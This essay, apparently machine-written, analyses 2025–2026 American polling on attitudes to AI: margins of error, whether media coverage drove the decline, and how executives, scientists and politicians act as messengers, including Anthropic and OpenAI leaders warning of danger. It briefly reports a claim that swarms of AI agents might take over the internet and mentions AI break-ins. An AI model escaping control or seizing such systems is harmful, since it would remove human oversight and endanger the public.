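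The September poll covered 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. Assume that the August poll had the same margin. Errors in two separate polls can add up or cancel out, so the margin on the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The true change therefore lies between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since the gap between 36% and 39% could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

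The fact that the September figure was the highest of the series also means little, because the latest of seven monthly polls would have a one in seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

Reuters and Ipsos would need more than 4,000 people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting a real rise of 3 points. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of that size from June 2026, with 4,531 respondents.

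Even if the rise were certain, its cause would be unclear. In the same weeks, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears for humanity, another put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaign. One poll before these events and one after can't separate their effects.

The 69% doesn't help much either, because it measures how many people say they followed the news, not how many changed their minds. If only those people had become more negative, the share of them with negative views would have had to rise by 4.3 points to produce a 3-point rise overall, but the margin of error for comparing their change with everyone else's would be about 9 points. People also exaggerate how much news they follow. Markus Prior found in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009) that American surveys overstated the audience for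 network television news about threefold.

The wording of a poll question affects the result much more than the month in which it is asked. In the ABC News poll, taken three weeks after the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. That is 18 points higher, a gap six times the rise that Reuters reported. The ABC News poll offered only degrees of good and bad, whereas half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer.

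### Did coverage cause the decline?

Opinion has changed by more than sampling error over longer periods. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, to 55%, between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. In Pew's, Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who are more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, though Pew changed the introduction to the question in between. In Australia, the share who think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits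 of artificial intelligence* (2026).

For media coverage to have caused this decline, the news must have become more negative, people must have noticed, what they read must have changed their minds, and the change must have lasted until they were polled.

The content analyses suggest that the news became more negative over the long run. Most of them end before 2025, though, so they provide little evidence about the year when American opinion fell fastest.

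People who follow more news seem more worried about AI. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* surveyed 1,000 Americans about AI in the 2024 election and found that worry was associated with news consumption, particularly television, but not with using tools like ChatGPT. Worry may also lead people to watch more news. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) partly avoided this problem by surveying the same people more than once, and found that reading technology news predicted later changes in support for AI. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) surveyed 981 American adults and found that media use predicted opinions of AI less well than trust did.

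The experiments show that an article can change minds, but they measured opinion immediately after people read it. The argument is weakest on whether the effect lasts. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a credible source had disappeared after four weeks. Outside an experiment, people also hear from both sides, and the Maryland respondents who read arguments for and against an AI rule ended up about as supportive as people who had read none. But people outside experiments see hundreds of stories about AI, and small effects could accumulate.

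Quinnipiac's March poll and Gallup's May poll both came before the summer's AI break-ins, so coverage of the break-ins, a popular explanation for the declines in those polls, can't have caused them.

### Other explanations

Personal use of AI is a poor alternative explanation for the decline. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. If bad experiences had caused the decline, users should be more negative than non-users. If use made people like AI, opinion should have improved, because Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024. People who like AI are probably more willing to use it. Rutgers University's *Americans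 Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that even among daily users, 48% are worried about AI, close to the 50% of all adults.

The ABC News poll gives some indirect evidence that media coverage shapes opinions of AI more than personal experience does. Fewer people called AI bad for them personally (49%) than bad for society (57%), and people know their own lives first-hand but know society largely through the news. However, on many subjects people tend to be more positive about their own lives than about the country, regardless of news coverage.

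Fear of job losses is a stronger rival explanation. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose by 13 points, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose by 11, more than in any other age group. But this fear is hard to separate from media coverage. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, and the fear was spread fairly evenly across ages, sexes and levels of education. If people were judging by their own workplaces, the differences would probably be larger. News of layoffs, which reaches everyone, may be a shared source of the fear.

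Experience with social media could explain why people expect the worst of technology companies. In 2020 Pew found that 64% of Americans thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. But that experience didn't suddenly change in 2025, so it can't easily explain why attitudes changed then. It also doesn't fit the differences by age well. Adults under 30 grew up with social media, yet in 2023 only 30% of them thought AI did more harm than good, 10 points below the national figure. By 2026 their figure was 8 points above the national one.

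In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of respondents who said that the people leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, while the share who said they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%. Most of the new critics may therefore be people who previously had no opinion. Media coverage could have led them to form one, but so could conversations or layoffs.

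Any explanation also has to account for attitudes in other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that attitudes have hardly changed since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Local news, local politics or the job market could explain why Americans and Australians have become more negative about AI since then. Coverage has probably contributed to the American decline, if only by making people aware of layoffs they would not otherwise have heard of, but nobody has measured how much.

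### Coverage and trust in a regulator

No published study seems to have measured how news about AI affects trust in an AI regulator. The Georgia State researchers asked how important federal regulation was, and Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second experiment. A person can favor regulation while distrusting the agency in charge of it.

The closest study is *Do Citizens Trust Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), a set of experiments in Belgium by Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues. Participants received information about the government's own AI projects, and the researchers measured their trust in the government. People's existing views of government, privacy and AI affected their trust more than the information did. The experiments covered a government that uses AI, so the results may not apply to one that regulates AI companies.

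*The hype effect*, a study of exaggerated science news about AI, found that more anxious people rated every type of source as less credible. This hints that, if the pattern extends to government institutes, an alarming story could persuade readers that AI needs a regulator while making them less likely to believe what the regulator tells them.

The accident of July 2026 would make a good test of how coverage affects trust. Researchers could show one group a report that blames the model and another a report with the same facts that blames AISI, then ask both groups whether they would rely on the institute's next warning. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in all, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for each of their first two experiments.

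## Executives, scientists and politicians as messengers

A messenger effect is a change in how people receive a claim or proposal because of who makes it. For example, readers may judge a news story about an AI accident by who is quoted in it. Political scientists call a signal from a politician, an expert or a prominent organisation an elite cue. People who have no time to study an issue can adopt the position of someone they trust, or reject the position of someone they don't.

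In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 Californian ballot with five competing measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured voted much like well-informed people. They used the industry's support mainly as a sign of what to avoid. A developer's endorsement could therefore reduce support for a regulator somewhat, especially among the many Americans who think AI companies propose rules for their own benefit.

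### Who can change belief in an institution

In *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg examine when elites can change people's belief that an international institution has the right to govern. They reason that few citizens know much about a body like the International Monetary Fund, so citizens rely on the judgement of people who seem to know more. In the experiments, respondents read praise or criticism of an institution from one of several sources and then rated the institution.

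In a 2021 study by Dellmuth and Tallberg of almost 10,000 people in three countries, national governments and civil society organisations changed opinion of institutions more than the institutions did by speaking for themselves. Criticism had more effect than praise, and it mattered little whether the speaker discussed an institution's procedures or its results.

The public knows even less about AISI and CAISSI than about the IMF, so the findings may well apply to them. If they do, AISI's own account of its July accident would have reassured fewer people than a favourable comment from a campaign group, and a minister's attack on the institute would reduce trust more than a minister's praise would raise it. The main reason the findings might not apply is that AISI and CAISSI belong to national governments, about which people already have firm opinions. An American who dislikes the president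 may take any official's praise of CAISSI as a reason to distrust it.

### Trust in the people who run the companies

Executives do much of the public talking about AI, and few Americans trust them. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" trust, and only 3% had a lot.

In August, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine named executives to act responsibly on AI. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. The technology site TechSpot reports that 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who talks about the dangers of AI more than most of his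 rivals, and 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points in a sample of this size.

These figures are weak evidence that talking about safety does nothing to increase trust in an executive. Trust and distrust add up to about 100% for each man, so the question apparently had no "don't know" option, and many people haven't heard of Amodei. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 adults in which 50% were not familiar with him. The figure for Altman was 31%, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026).

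| Executive | Trusted on AI, ages 18–34 (CNBC) | Not familiar (Verasight) | Favourable / unfavourable (Verasight) | Net rating among voters (co/efficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | – | – | −3 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | 31% | 18% / 28% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | – | – | −66 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 26–29% | 45% | 18% / 12% | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | 50% | 12% / 13% | −33 |

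Name recognition could explain the whole gap between Altman and Amodei. Suppose that 42% of the people who know of either man trust him, and that 6% of the people who don't know of him say they do. Altman's score would be 0.69 × 42 + 0.31 × 6, or 31%, and Amodei's would be 0.50 × 42 + 0.50 × 6, or 24%. Anyone can find two rates that fit two scores, so this match proves little, but the same rates also predict 26% for Huang, which is about right. In a poll with no "don't know" option, people who don't know of Huang may be counted as distrusting him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) found that more adults liked him than disliked him, yet about 70% of CNBC's young respondents said they did not trust him.

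Fame alone does not explain the CNBC poll, in which Zuckerberg came slightly behind Altman despite being much better known. In a January survey for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, 18% of respondents had no opinion of Zuckerberg and 44% had none of Altman. Verasight's figures also cover all adults, and young people probably know these men better than their parents do.

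Amodei did better than Altman in polls that let respondents say they didn't know. Among Verasight's respondents with an opinion, 48% viewed Amodei favourably and 39% Altman. The co/efficient survey of registered voters, published by Veleonis, also put Amodei ahead, although both men's ratings were far worse than in Verasight's poll. These polls don't establish that Amodei's warnings caused his lead. Altman is better known and has attracted more controversy, and opinion of Amodei could fall too as more people hear of him.

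Company reputations have also become more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the most visible American brands, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). People may therefore begin to see an executive's endorsement of an oversight body as a partisan signal as well as an industry one.

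### Scientists

Americans trust scientists much more than the leaders of AI companies. The Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Quinnipiac worded its question differently, but that can hardly explain a 50-point gap. A study of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, found that people in most countries trusted scientists at least moderately. Even scientists are a partisan cue in the United States, where Pew's figure was 88% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans.

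The public may trust AI scientists less than other scientists. In 2025, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they doubted that AI scientists were careful enough about unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists differed less by party than views of climate scientists did.

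Many of the best-known AI scientists work for developers, and it is unclear whether the public sees them as scientists or as company spokespeople. AISI's staff are scientists employed by a government, so opinions of that government may affect how people receive what they say. University researchers who are independent of developers and governments would probably be the most credible messengers for an overseer's findings, if the overseer gives them enough information to judge those findings.

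### Two experiments on who is speaking

Polls about trust in a speaker don't show whether that speaker changes people's minds about a proposal. Verasight tested this in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who sits with the Democrats. The bill would require AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed the bill, and the other half read that Sanders had.

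Support for the proposal was 69% without Sanders' name and 64% with it. After weighting, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, whereas chance would usually produce a change of no more than 8 or 9 points. If Republicans made up between a third and a half of each group, their change accounts for most or all of the overall fall. Naming Sanders therefore seems to have reduced support among Republicans without noticeably raising it among others.

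Naming Sanders also made opinions firmer. Strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%, while mild support fell from 48% to 40%. These changes are small. Support fell by 12 points among adults under 30, about as much as among Republicans. Sanders has long been popular with young adults, so this drop has no obvious explanation and is a reason not to read much into the subgroup results. Nearly half of Republicans still supported the transfer after reading who had proposed it, so naming him weakened the agreement between the parties but did not end it.

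The experiment concerned who should own AI companies, but Sanders has since proposed a regulator too. According to ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026), in September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety standards. Many Republicans favour such an agency when pollsters don't name a sponsor. Verasight's result suggests that some of them would stop supporting it if they knew Sanders had proposed it.

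Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one of four short texts about AI's effect on the environment. Each text was either positive, about saving energy in buildings, or negative, about the electricity that AI uses, and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Respondents then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100, and the group that read nothing averaged 8.5.

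| Change in rating compared with no text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message changed opinions a great deal, but who delivered it made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger significantly affected only one, the preference for a refrigerator with AI, and one such result among so many could easily be chance. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by 5 points overall on the 200-point scale, and by nearly 8 points when it came from a scientist. That implies an increase of about 3 points when it came from a news outlet, but the study is too small to show that this gap is real.

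The two sources were also more alike than they sound, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both texts carried a scientist's authority. The source mattered far more in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, which compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. A messenger probably makes a large difference only when people have strong, opposite feelings about the alternatives, as Republicans do about Sanders. Since 74% of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, replacing the scientist in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment with a chief executive might have produced a much bigger effect.

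### An executive who calls the product dangerous

People usually discount speakers who have something to gain and give more weight to those who argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded readers more when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous and asks for regulation also seems to be arguing against his own interest.

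In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license the most powerful models and could take a licence away.

The warnings of September 2026 were starker. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at the company backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are.

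Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

An executive's warning that AI could destroy the world can be read in at least three ways. The executive may believe it and accept the damage to his business. He may be marketing the product, since a technology that dangerous sounds powerful and investors like powerful products. Or he may be trying to shape the rules by reaching legislators first. An executive can have all three motives at once, but they lead us to expect different behaviour.

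| | Costly honesty | Marketing | Shaping the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker gives up | Money or speed, even if rivals don't follow | Nothing of value | Less than rivals give up |
| What he says in private | The same, or worse | That the danger is exaggerated | That regulation is coming and the company should write it |
| Which laws he supports | Laws that bind his own company first | Laws in general, with little interest in details | Laws that suit his company and burden its rivals |

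Anthropic's share offering in November was the largest ever. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) reports that its seven founders sold shares worth $1.96 billion, about $280 million of it Amodei's. His essay may have hurt the company, but it did not put investors off. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which looks like a bigger sacrifice. But Nolan reported that the timetable had already slipped towards 2027, and Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) suggests that Altman may only have announced a delay OpenAI had already planned.

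The proposals in Amodei's essay are a better test of honesty. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he proposed three steps and that Anthropic promised to take one of them on its own, giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. The other two steps need agreement among AI companies in democracies and then among countries. Anthropic kept its promise within five weeks by admitting METR's staff. But access for evaluators doesn't slow a company down much, and METR's November report concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably sped up. Only slowing down without waiting for rivals would be clear evidence that the company is honest even when honesty hurts its business. Amodei could answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, and he may be right, but an executive who never meant to slow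 down could make the same argument.

The evidence about what executives and researchers say in private counts against the view that their warnings are marketing. Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear privately (quoted in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026)). Hubinger and Marks had no obvious commercial reason to tell the public, weeks before a share offering, that their employer's product might kill everyone. ASCII.jp reports that some people on X suspected a coordinated campaign for regulation, but that no independent evidence has emerged of a political group or funder behind Coxon. Internal documents would be stronger evidence than anyone's recollection, and California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce some.

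Executives' choice of warnings also suggests that they don't expect alarming predictions to attract investors. Amodei once predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. By August 2026, as his company and Altman's prepared to sell shares, he was calling it a multiplier of output, and Altman had changed his message in a similar way (Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). In the same month, Fortune published an article on what Amodei could learn from the airline industry's "painful lesson" about marketing and safety (Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*).

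Altman's record on legislation best fits the view that executives call for regulation in order to shape it. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release, although he had proposed something similar two years earlier. He may have changed his mind, but the shift came just after the White House had turned against regulation.

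Amodei's record is more mixed. He says that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading developers and give smaller rivals an advantage. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 in 2025 supports this claim, because the law's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. He also favours a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. That could be a practical way to hire expert staff quickly, or a way for developers to fund and perhaps influence their own regulator. The outcome would depend on the details, especially who appoints its board and whether it could stop a release.

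This evidence makes it likely that Amodei believes what he says about the danger, but it does not make Anthropic trustworthy. Coxon himself thinks people at the company understand the stakes and carry on because they trust no one else to be responsible. Many people would still doubt the company's integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because they reject the principle that a company may build something that could kill them if a rival would otherwise build it. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the AI safety movement, who presumably never doubted that it took the danger seriously.

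### Does candour earn trust?

In mid-August, Amodei described the public's view of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them, and that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive. He claimed that honesty about the risks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and may be better.

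There is some support for this. Mark Zuckerberg tried the opposite that month, publishing a 6,500-word manifesto that promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and criticised developers who predict mass unemployment. The journalist Russell Brandom, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), argued that the manifesto showed how the industry had lost people's trust in the first place. In polls, most Americans distrust both the executives who warn about AI and those who reassure.

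People may accept a warning about AI without trusting the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, at least 47% must have held both views. Some of them may fear AI because they distrust the people who build it.

A visible sacrifice may do more for a company's reputation than any essay. In spring 2026 the consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked people about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, for which the Defense Department blacklisted the company. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) reports praise from supporters of both parties, some of whom took the blacklisting as proof that the company was right. The question described the refusal in terms that few people would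 object to, so the praise may partly reflect dislike of surveillance. The praise also had limits, since few adults in June trusted Anthropic over the government on the safety of its model.

Coxon's audience also looked at what he had given up. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). That is better evidence of sincerity than Amodei has offered, but it shows only what Coxon feared, because he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at a Stanford University event in November. People on social media ridiculed him for saying he was keeping them because he liked money. A few days later, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*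 (2026), he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations.
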